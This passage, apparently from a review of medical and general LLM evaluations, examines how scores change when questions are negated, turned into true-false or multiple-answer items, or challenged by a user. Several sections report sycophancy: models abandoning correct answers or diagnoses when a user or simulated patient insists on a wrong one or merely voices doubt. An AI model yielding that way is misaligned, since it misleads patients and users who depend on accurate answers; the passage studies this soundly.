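Recent general models still make such mistakes on open-ended questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked them again with a "not" inserted. Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the negated version. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

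The six open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. If missing knowledge caused the failures, the opposite should happen, since someone sure that Madrid is the capital should easily name another city. Yoon and colleagues traced the cause inside several of these models. Under negation, the models suppress the original answer and promote a favourite alternative of the same kind, such as Paris, but the suppression is too weak when the original answer has strong support.

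The researchers then trained one of these models, Gemma 3-12B, to make a stronger correction when it was more confident. On five benchmarks it had not trained on, the share of negated questions for which it changed its answer rose from 47% to 85%. Its accuracy on the original questions rose only from 37.2% to 37.4%, so it seems to have learned to handle negation without learning more facts.

People seldom ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer "Madrid". This misreading is less likely with a negated true-false statement, because "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is an ordinary false sentence.

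### Accepting a statement and its negation

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) notes that models can contradict themselves when they judge a statement and its negation separately. In an example from the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

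Even without an answer key, we can tell that one of those answers is wrong. But the contradiction doesn't show that the model is ignorant about albatrosses, since it may have overlooked the "not" or may tend to answer "true". The question "Is an albatross not an organism?" is also slightly ambiguous, because it can invite agreement that an albatross is one. Plain statements avoid this ambiguity.

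Adding a false fact helps to separate the other two explanations. Suppose a model judges four statements about treatments for Parkinson's disease:

| Model | Levodopa is a treatment | Levodopa is not a treatment | Warfarin is a treatment | Warfarin is not a treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both facts and reads "not" | True | False | False | True |
| Knows both facts but overlooks "not" | True | True | False | False |
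| Always answers "true" | True | True | True | True |
| Always answers "false" | False | False | False | False |

The last three models all score 50%, and none masters either fact. But the model that overlooks "not" knows as much about the drugs as the first model. PretexEval includes statements of all four kinds, so researchers could use its data to count these patterns, but the published averages combine the four kinds.

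### Leaning towards true or false

Survey designers avoid yes-or-no questions because people lean towards agreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models for a similar tendency on nine tasks in English, German and Polish. Putting the questions in yes-or-no form significantly changed the models' answers across tasks and languages.

For medical facts, the best evidence on which way models lean comes from *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). To test recall without the reasoning that exam questions demand, the researchers took single facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and relations. They turned each fact into one short true statement, then made three false ones by replacing one of its terms with others of the same type. For example, one false statement says that a multivitamin tablet contains the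 cholesterol drug Lipitor.

With three false statements for every true one, always answering "false" scores 75%. Li and colleagues report the results for true and false statements separately, so it is possible to give both equal weight:

| Models | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Published accuracy | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (average of three) | 69% | 88% | 83% | 79% |
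| Claude 3 (average of two) | 78% | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Llama-3 (average of four) | 39% | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| MeLLaMA-13B (medical) | 79% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Always answers "false" | 0% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The GPT models' lead over Claude 3 shrinks from six points to about one when true and false statements are weighted equally, so most of the lead came from answering "false" more often. The Llama-3 models scored below 75% on the published measure but still did better than chance. Most of the models tested leaned towards answering "false". Li and colleagues see this as a sign of limited medical knowledge, since a model that doesn't recognise a fact may call it false.

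In this test, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 70% of true statements and rejected 86% of false ones. In signal detection terms, its d′ was about 1.6 and its c about 0.3, meaning it leaned somewhat toward answering "false". With true and false statements weighted equally, the best threshold would raise its accuracy only from 78% to 79%. A lean of this size can't produce the model's 13-point shortfall in MultifacetEval, though the lean may be stronger when a statement comes with a long case history.

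A model's lean can also change with the material. In the same test, GPT-4o-mini accepted 74% of true statements and rejected 87% of false ones, so it leaned towards "false". But *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested the same model on questions based on clinical guidelines, and it was right only 31.6% of the time when the answer was "No". For instance, it said that dry needling (a treatment with thin needles) gives extra benefit to people already having physiotherapy for chronic neck pain, but according to the guideline it doesn't. One likely reason for the difference is that a random substitution often produces an absurd statement that is easy to reject, while guidelines discuss treatments that someone had good reason to try.

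Random substitution can also produce statements that are accidentally true. Li and colleagues checked for this only against the facts they had collected, which may omit real links between diseases and symptoms. The models scored 41% on signs and symptoms, whereas always answering "false" would have scored 75% if the mix of true and false statements was the same in that category. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to rare terms such as "swallow syncope" (fainting when swallowing). Rarity explains why a model would guess, but a score this low means the models accepted a large share of the supposedly false statements, some of which may have been true.

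Even a label taken directly from the database can be debatable. For example, GPT-4o-mini rejected a statement that the main site of a bile duct tumour is the gastrointestinal tract. The statement is true according to the database, but many doctors would say that the bile duct drains into the tract and is not part of it.

Li and colleagues also let the models look up relevant entries in their collection of facts before answering. GPT-4o then accepted 99% of true statements, up from 64%, and rejected 96% of false ones, up from 92%. The collection contained the true facts, so this mostly tested whether GPT-4o could match a statement to a text. But it shows that GPT-4o could handle the true-false form when given the information. Its original errors on these short, plain statements are therefore better evidence that it didn't know or couldn't recall the facts than errors on negated statements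 or converted exam questions would be. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, accepted 96% of true statements when given the entries but rejected only 14% of false ones, as if any related text were enough to make a statement true.

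## Questions with several right answers and questions that ask for a correction

A multiple-answer question amounts to several true-false questions that share a single mark. Suppose a model has to choose every common medication for Parkinson's disease from levodopa, pramipexole, rasagiline, warfarin and isoniazid. The first three are right. The model isn't told how many to choose, so it has to judge every drug, and only one of the 31 possible selections (there would be 15 with four options) earns the mark.

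### How small errors add up

If a model judges each of a question's five options correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right on 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of questions. It makes exactly one mistake on another 33%, which is about 80% of the questions it fails. To score 90% on whole questions, it would have to judge about 98% of the options correctly.

Researchers call this all-or-nothing rule exact match. It gives the same zero to a completely wrong answer and a partly right one, as *SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy benchmark, points out. Two other measures help tell them apart. Precision is the share of chosen options that are right, and recall is the share of right options that the model chose.

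| Selection | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levodopa, pramipexole, rasagiline | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Levodopa | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| All five drugs | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Warfarin, isoniazid | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Low recall means that the model missed right options, and low precision means that it chose wrong ones. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a model that chooses every option is guaranteed perfect recall.

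Models seem to leave out right options more often than they add wrong ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that on 927 cybersecurity questions with several right answers, eight models gave just one letter 10% to 33% of the time. The wording may partly explain this, because the general instructions asked for "the correct answers" while some questions seemed to call for only one. When *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skills, tried giving half credit for incomplete selections, every model's score clearly rose, which suggests that many of the zeros came from omissions.

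### SATA-Bench

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 "select all that apply" questions. The models were told in the prompt that each question has at least two right options; the average is three or four. The questions cover reading comprehension, news topics, events, toxic comments, biomedical topics and laws. Most require the model to understand or label a given text, so they test recall of facts less than MultifacetEval does.

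| Test-taker | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Average number chosen, minus number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 | 37.8% | 85.4% | 77.2% | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 |

The best score was o3's 41.8%, on questions with roughly ten options on average. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 92% of the time would get only 43% of questions completely right. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

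Xu and colleagues attribute the models' errors to choosing too few options and avoiding certain letters. They suspect that models choose too few because developers mostly train and test them on questions with one right answer. Llama 3.1 70B fits this pattern well, since the options it picked were usually right but it picked about one too few. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit it, because it chose almost exactly the right number on average but chose too many or too few on more than half of the questions.

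The researchers also tried to help three of the models, which averaged 33.0% without help. Telling them to consider each option in turn didn't help (30.5%), but telling them how many options were right raised the average to 54.0%. When the researchers split each question into single-answer questions, one for each right option, the models got every part right for 45.5% of the original questions.

Signal detection theory suggests why giving models the number of right answers helps so much. A model told that three options are right can rank the options and take the top three, but without the number it needs a threshold for what counts as right. The 21-point gain is therefore a rough estimate of the points lost to badly placed thresholds. But the models still failed 46% of the questions when given the number, so most of their failures had some other cause.

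### The thalassaemia study

Newer models also do worst on this type of question in medicine. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,080 questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. All the questions came from one Chinese training textbook, and each model answered them in five separate rounds.

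| Model | Single-answer (600 questions) | Multiple-answer (240) | True-false (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.0% | 82.2% | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.4% | 83.2% | over 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% |

Zhong and colleagues don't say that the three sets of questions cover the same facts, and the sets differ in size. So although their study compares question forms, it can't provide a mastery rate. The multiple-answer questions may have covered harder material.

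Even if all the facts were equally hard, ChatGPT-5.2's lower multiple-answer score wouldn't necessarily mean weaker knowledge. With five options per question, judging 97% of the options correctly would be enough to score 87%. With four or five options, its chance-corrected scores are about 0.94 for single-answer questions and 0.87 for both multiple-answer and true-false questions, so the last two forms were about equally hard for it.

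The models were also less stable on multiple-answer questions. ChatGPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all five rounds on 84% of them, while each of the four models did so on at least 92% of single-answer questions. If the researchers had required a right answer in all five rounds, ChatGPT-5.2's multiple-answer score would have fallen to 84% or lower, even with no change to the form of the questions.

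Multiple-answer scores were also a poor guide to how the models handled the records of 150 real couples seeking genetic advice. Grok had by far the lowest multiple-answer score but made 30 severe errors on these cases, fewer than Gemini (48) or DeepSeek (61), though more than ChatGPT-5.2 (6). Four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Checking someone else's answer

To answer a revision question, a model must judge the given answer and, if it is wrong, find the right one. It can reject a right answer, accept a wrong one, or replace a wrong one with another wrong one. Judging and correcting an answer may also require different facts. If Alice says that warfarin treats Parkinson's disease, a model can reject her answer using only facts about warfarin, but it needs other facts to choose levodopa.

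The first step is harder if the model tends to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. They disagree about its cause. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work that traces it to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites two conflicting results. In a 2022 study, models already agreed with users' opinions before such training, but a later test of OpenAI models found little or no sign of this.

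In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested which parts of a user's message change the answers of small open models to short factual questions. Asking again or agreeing with the model rarely changed a wrong answer to a right one. Naming an answer often changed the model's answer, whether the named answer was right or wrong. For 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice, asking again fixed two answers and starting a new chat fixed none, but stating the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

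A model's agreement with a right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, because the model may just be repeating it. Sycophancy can also make a model give up something it knows, which may partly explain the stronger models' lower revision scores in MultifacetEval.

### Giving up a right diagnosis

For *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases, 527 of them adapted from MedQA. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was one of the wrong options from the original question. Gemma-3-27B accepted even invented diseases half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

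The models often switched to a third diagnosis instead. When the patient believed a distractor, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted that diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. Some of these changes may have corrected a wrong first diagnosis, but accuracy fell overall for every model. On the MedQA cases, the loss ranged from 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 32 for Gemma-3-27B. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12. The patient provided no medical evidence, so missing facts can't explain these losses.

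When the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. A neutral follow-up question caused far fewer changes in most models. Doubt alone can therefore change a model's answer, in addition to any effect of the patient suggesting a different one.

The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that small open models handled challenges better when they had room to reason. After each multiple-choice answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a is the model's accuracy before this challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, its accuracy changes by:

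Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge helps only if a, the model's initial accuracy, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B started at 66% on MMLU. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and gained 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected just 12.3% and its accuracy fell slightly. Challenges are risky for a model that is usually right, because it has few wrong answers to correct. A model with 95% accuracy and the same two rates as Qwen3-4B in the longer test would lose about 11 points.

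Larger models also respond differently from smaller ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and under four of the six civil challenges, 84.6% to 94.1% of its replies with visible working ended with the correct answer. When a fairly confident user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in in 98% of its replies without visible working, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A simple count of changed answers would not show whether a model had recalculated or given in.

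### Finding errors in clinical notes

Checking medical records requires the same two steps, but no question points to the possible mistake. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or with one deliberate error. Most are based on MedQA questions, and the other 488 come from real hospital notes. A model has to say whether a text contains an error and, if so, identify the sentence and rewrite it. In one example, the text says a doctor gave methotrexate, which the model should replace with prednisone.

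| Test-taker | Correctly judged whether there was an error | Also identified the right sentence, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 35.4% |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |

The two doctors checked 569 of the 925 test texts, so the comparison with the models is approximate. Always answering that there is an error would score 51.3% in the first column. The difference between the columns is the share of all texts in which the test-taker correctly reported an error but blamed the wrong sentence. A yes-or-no score alone would have given these answers full credit. The share was 23% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14% for Doctor 1.

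The scores for the corrections themselves are harder to interpret because Ben Abacha and colleagues used automatic measures of each correction's similarity to a reference text. Doctor 1 scored 0.45 out of 1 and o1-preview scored 0.70. Since Doctor 1 was the best at detecting errors, the low score may reflect differences in wording more than medical mistakes.

Some of the supposed errors may also be debatable. One MedQA question asks how to manage a newborn's broken collarbone. The right answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt, and one distractor is to splint the arm. An exam candidate who sees both options can tell that pinning the sleeve is better, but a careful reader of a note that mentions only a splint might not see an error.

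Newer models don't do much better with the same prompt. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) tested only whether models could tell whether a text contained an error. Grok 4 scored 67.4%, GPT-5 66.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered 97.2% of the Japanese licensing questions correctly, scored 54.7%.

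An automatic procedure for improving the prompt then raised GPT-5's score to 78.5%, close to Doctor 1's. GPT-5's parameters hadn't changed, so the original score had understated what it could do. But some of the gain may have come from information GPT-5 didn't already have, because the procedure learned from corrected examples and could add medical hints to the prompt.

### Rejecting one's own answer

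Models sometimes reject their own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a test of whether a model's answers agree with its later checks of them.

If a test only asked a model whether its answer was right, a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. For factual questions, the researchers therefore had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then asked it in a new prompt which was correct. In 95.3% of cases, GPT-4 picked the answer it had originally written as the correct one. Across five kinds of task, it averaged only 75.8%, where guessing would score 50%.

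The 95.3% means that GPT-4 rarely contradicted itself on facts when it could compare two answers. It might have done worse judging one answer alone. A model can also be consistent but wrong if it makes the same mistake twice. *RankAlign* (2025) uses a finer measure, the correlation between how strongly a model favours various answers when producing them and when checking them. Training can raise this correlation. The method in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) raised it by up to 27 points more than the best earlier method did.

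For facts, the more common problem may be that models can recognise an answer they can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to check each fact before they learned to state it. During further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the invented ones much faster than the ability to check them.

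Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT 5.4. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average of 84%. Correcting for chance lowers that average to 68%, still well above 50%, so guessing alone doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new. Neither an open question nor a true-false question about the new answer alone would reveal this conflict.

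## How clinicians and reasoning models do on reformulated questions

MultifacetEval, the four-form test from 2024, tested models that were already old, and no doctor took it. Zhou and colleagues addressed both problems in MultiCogEval, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They tested 40 models, including two that reason at length before answering, and gave a sample of the questions to four clinicians.

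They also dropped the all-or-nothing rule. For the reformulated exam questions, they report average accuracy in each form, corrected for chance, so none of the fall on those questions comes from multiplying marks together.

### Six new questions from each old one

The starting material is 795 five-option questions from MedQA and 2,816 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. Zhou and colleagues call these the low level, since they regard choosing from a list as a test of basic recall. For the middle level, they rewrote every question in three forms, with two versions of each:

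- Statement: This is a true-false question, with the right option in one version and a distractor in the other.
- Revision: Alice's answer is right in one version and wrong in the other.
- Answer presence: The model must say whether the right answer is among the options. In one version it is, and in the other a new distractor has taken its place. The prompt warns that there is a 50% chance that the answer is missing.

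One question describes a 25-year-old man with shoulder pain and asks which enzyme he most likely lacks. The right answer is homogentisic acid oxidase. In the second answer-presence version, tyrosine aminotransferase replaces it, so the model should reply "no".

All seven questions come from one exam question, so the low and middle levels cover almost exactly the same knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the statements and the new distractors, and three doctors who checked a batch of 100 found about 5% of them faulty. Correcting for chance magnifies the effect of such errors. If 5% of the true-false labels are wrong, a perfect test-taker scores 95%, which becomes 90% after correction.

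### The fall depends on the form

The table shows chance-corrected accuracy, averaged over MedQA and MedMCQA. The reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which the researchers treat as the counterparts of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Original questions | Revision | Statements | Answer presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 66.3% | 58.8% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 67.4% | 53.7% | 6.3% |
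| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 81.9% | 81.6% | 69.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 52.1% | 42.2% | 18.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 81.3% | 79.9% | 67.1% | 46.7% |

GPT-4o lost 5 points on revision questions, 12 on statements and 49 on answer presence. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on only about a tenth of the questions to save money, so gaps of a few points between the two models mean little. The differences between question forms are much larger.

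The published middle-level score averages the three forms, so it depends heavily on which forms the researchers chose. DeepSeek-V3 averages 42.4%, 30 points below its score on the original questions. If the answer presence form were left out, it would average 60.6%, 12 points below the original score.

How far scores fall also varies between small models. On MedQA, Llama3-8B scored 37% on the original questions and 11% at the middle level. Qwen2.5-7B started only slightly higher, at 43%, but still scored 27% at the middle level.

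#### How much of the fall the harder task predicts

Even with the same knowledge, it is harder to say whether a list contains the right answer than to choose the best option from it. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much harder. Suppose a model replies "yes" whenever the evidence for at least one option exceeds its threshold t. With five options, its accuracy is:

P(judging presence correctly) = ½ [1 − Φ(t − d′) Φ(t)⁴] + ½ Φ(t)⁵

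The first term covers lists that contain the right answer, where the model goes wrong only if all five options fall below the threshold. The second covers lists of five wrong options, all of which must fall below the threshold for the model to be correct. Each model's d′ is calculated from its score on the original MedQA questions, and that d′ and the best possible threshold are used to predict its scores on the other forms. All figures in the table are chance-corrected.

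| Model | Original MedQA questions | Statements: predicted | Statements: actual | Answer presence: predicted | Answer presence: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 72% | 68% | 53% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 72% | 57% | 53% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 83% | 77% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 59% | 48% | 38% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 81% | 77% | 65% | 63% |

The task's greater difficulty predicts almost all of o3-mini's drop in score on answer presence and more than half of its drop on statements. For GPT-4o, it predicts more than half of the drop on both forms. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o on the original MedQA questions, so its predicted scores are the same, but it did little better than guessing on answer presence. A model that replied "yes" to nearly every list would get such a score whatever it knew about medicine. The published figures combine the two versions of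 each question, so they can't confirm whether DeepSeek-V3 did this.

These predictions are only illustrations, like the earlier ones. They probably understate the difficulty of answer presence, because GPT-4o was prompted to write misleading distractors, which may be more tempting than the exam's own.

### What reasoning first changes

The reasoning models scored higher at both levels and lost less accuracy between them. DeepSeek-V3 fell 30 points, from 72.1% on the original questions to 42.4% at the middle level, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell 16 points, from 81.9% to 65.5%. GPT-4o-mini fell 21 points, from 59.0% to 37.7%, while the reasoning model o3-mini fell 17 points, from 81.3% to 64.5%.

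The improvement varies by question type. DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the original questions but 39 points higher on answer presence. The reasoning models scored almost the same on revision questions as on the original ones, so seeing Alice's answer hardly affected them. The remaining gap comes from statements and especially answer presence.

A likely reason is that the reasoning models could work out the answer first and then look for it in the list, while the ordinary models had to reply immediately. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, which probably taught it few new medical facts. If so, much of DeepSeek-V3's failure on answer presence did not come from a lack of medical knowledge. The comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said that they share an underlying model.

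Reasoning helps less when a question asks for a single fact, because a model that hasn't learned the fact has little to reason from. On answer presence, o3-mini scored 63% on MedQA but 31% on MedMCQA, where many questions test a single fact and don't describe a patient.

A second study, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), changed only the prompt, testing 17 models with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models had to choose the right answer or, when it was missing, "None of the Above". On average, the instruction raised the rate at which they correctly chose "None of the Above" by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on difficult cases from a medical journal. It barely changed how often they chose the right answer when it was there (up 0.6, up 0.7 and down 2.0 points, respectively). The pattern matches MultiCogEval, but the effects are much smaller, perhaps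 because most of these models had no special training in reasoning.

When Guo and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to think step by step, its accuracy on the ordinary questions with four options fell by 10 to 13 points.

### Diagnosing patients from hospital records

MultiCogEval's high level uses 2,176 records of real patients admitted to a Boston hospital, covering 42 diseases. The model receives a patient's history, can request a physical examination, laboratory tests, cultures and scans, and then gives a diagnosis.

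The patient records match the exam questions much more loosely. Zhou and colleagues used a program to find the names of diseases in the exam questions, then selected patients whose main diagnosis was one of those diseases, so the levels share diseases but not facts. One MedMCQA question asks at which stage of the malaria parasite's life cycle a preventive drug acts. A doctor could diagnose every malaria patient correctly without knowing that, so failing on the records is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the facts in the exam questions.

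DeepSeek-V3 scored 19.4%, DeepSeek-R1 26.5% and o3-mini 15.1%. These scores are low largely because a correct diagnosis gets credit only in proportion to the share of the tests in the patient's record that the model requested. DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease in 53.6% of cases but requested only 30.0% of the tests. Had it diagnosed every patient correctly with the same requests, it would still have scored only about 30%.

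The researchers chose this rule because missing an important test can be more harmful than ordering an unnecessary one. But their prompt told the models to request tests "only when necessary for diagnosis", and a model that followed this instruction lost marks for it.

### The same tasks given to clinicians

To check that the higher levels are harder, Zhou and colleagues gave 100 items to four licensed clinicians with three to eight years of experience. The items were 20 original MedQA questions, 20 questions in each of the three middle-level forms and 20 hospital records. The clinicians scored 68.8% at the low level, 54.2% at the middle level and 23.5% at the high level. On average, they rated the difficulty of the three levels at 5.0, 6.0 and 7.5 out of 10.

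It isn't entirely clear how to compare the clinicians' scores with the models'. The researchers describe the clinicians' scores as percentages of correct answers, which suggests they weren't corrected for chance. The scores are also consistent with raw counts, since 68.8% is 55 out of 80 answers and 54.2% is 130 out of 240. If so, guessing would score 20% at the low level. At the middle level it would score about 40% to 44%, depending on how often the guesser accepts Alice's answer. After correction for guessing, the clinicians' score would fall from 61% to roughly 20%, or about 40 points. On the same kind of MedQA questions, GPT-4o fell by 21 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 34.

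But 68.8% is also the chance-corrected score for 60 right answers out of 80. If the researchers corrected the clinicians' scores for chance, as they did the models', the clinicians' scores fell by only 15 points, about as much as those of the two reasoning models.

On either reading, people with medical training also do worse when the form of a question changes, so a model's lower score is not in itself evidence that it lacks something doctors have. The results at the high level support this, since clinicians scored 23.5%, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

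The sample is too small to show whether doctors' or models' scores fall further. With 20 original questions, the clinicians' low-level score could easily be off by 10 points or more in either direction. The researchers also drew the questions for each form separately, so most of the reformulated questions probably tested different facts from the originals. And they give only one middle-level score for the clinicians, which doesn't show whether the doctors lost most of their marks on answer presence, as the models did, or on plain statements.

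#### Students and surgeons

The studies of students are larger and better matched. The biology students who scored 67% on multiple choice and 36% on sets of true-false statements saw the same statements in both formats. Couch, Hubbard and Brassil concluded that multiple-choice questions systematically overestimate how many students have mastered a question and underestimate how many have mixed or partial ideas. They also found that the share of students who choose an option poorly predicts the share who would accept it if asked about it separately. Testing each fact with one multiple-choice question therefore overstates what people know, as it does for language models.

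Experienced doctors can also score very low when a question has several right answers. *Knowledge Gaps in Evidence-Based Extravasation Management* surveyed surgical specialists in Türkiye about extravasation, the leakage of a drug from a vein into the surrounding tissue. They got 76% to 90% right on basic definitions, but only 14% to 27% on items that required choosing every right option and no wrong one. One item asked for the four features of the most severe grade of injury. At most 59% of the specialists recognised any one feature, and 13.9% chose all four and nothing else. If each specialist had a 59% chance of recognising each feature independently, about 12% would have recognised all four. The definitions and the multiple-answer items covered different facts, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from the question format.

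### The newest models

Ordinary exam questions now reveal little about the best models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems (2026)* describes MedQA as near its ceiling and no longer able to distinguish leading models. A test like MultiCogEval, which covers the same medical facts in several forms, would be more informative, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published such a test of this year's models. Most studies of recent models compare the original question with a single changed version.

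The best results come from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), which replaced the right option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers is correct". The table shows how often four models then chose a wrong option.

| Model | Right on 100 original questions | Wrong choice after the change, same 100 | Wrong choice after the change, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
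| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 18% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 12% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 11% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 6% | 7.7% |

These drops are much smaller than those of most older models, and smaller than signal detection theory predicts. Under that theory, a model with 94% accuracy and a threshold halfway between the two curves would wrongly accept an option on about 22% of the changed questions.

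The set-up favoured the models, however. All four reasoned before answering, and the prompt told them that one option might mean that the answer was not listed. The new option was also always right, so a model biased towards choosing it would score higher. In the test by Handler and colleagues, which mixed changed and unchanged questions, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 still chose an answer 81% of the time when the right one was missing. On MedMCQA, Afrasyab's four models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time, so models again did worse on bare factual questions than on case histories.

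The wording of the last option matters too. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected the other options about half the time when the last option was "None of the Above". The rate fell to 25% when Guo and colleagues changed that option to "I don't know", and to 20% with "I need assistance". The cases and the wrong options were the same each time, so the difference can't come from what GPT-5.2 knew about the diseases.

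Removing the options altogether still lowers scores a lot. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% on diagnosis questions with options and 57.0% without them. On one set of skin cases, GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 84.8% and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 94.9% to 60.6%. Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that smaller models depend more on the options. On average, each developer's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them. Two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

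The Polish study by Lasik and colleagues comes closest to testing 2026 models on several forms of each question, though it gives each exam question only one new form. Some Polish questions have options such as "answers C and D are correct". The researchers deleted these options and asked for the full set of right answers. They changed other questions so that none of the options was right. Their best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77.3% on the original versions and 47.0% on the changed ones. Part of this fall comes from the fact that an exact set of answers is harder to guess. Where possible, the researchers also restricted the models' output to the answer, which left no room for written reasoning. They tested no leading commercial models.

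Doctors and models have been compared only on the original multiple-choice questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite expert scores of 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA. Their best model scores were 94.7% on MedQA, above the experts, and 83.8% on MedMCQA, below them. The expert scores don't show how much doctors' performance would drop without answer options.

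## Tests of the same kind outside medicine

Researchers have run similar tests on general knowledge, mathematics, literature and game theory. Some of these tests change only the wording of a question, while others ask for a longer answer or set a different task that draws on the same knowledge. The bigger the change, the more likely a lower score reflects a harder task.

### The same question in other words

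In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. SimpleQA contains questions about short facts that are hard to recall, TruthfulQA contains questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. The models answered in free text rather than choosing from options.

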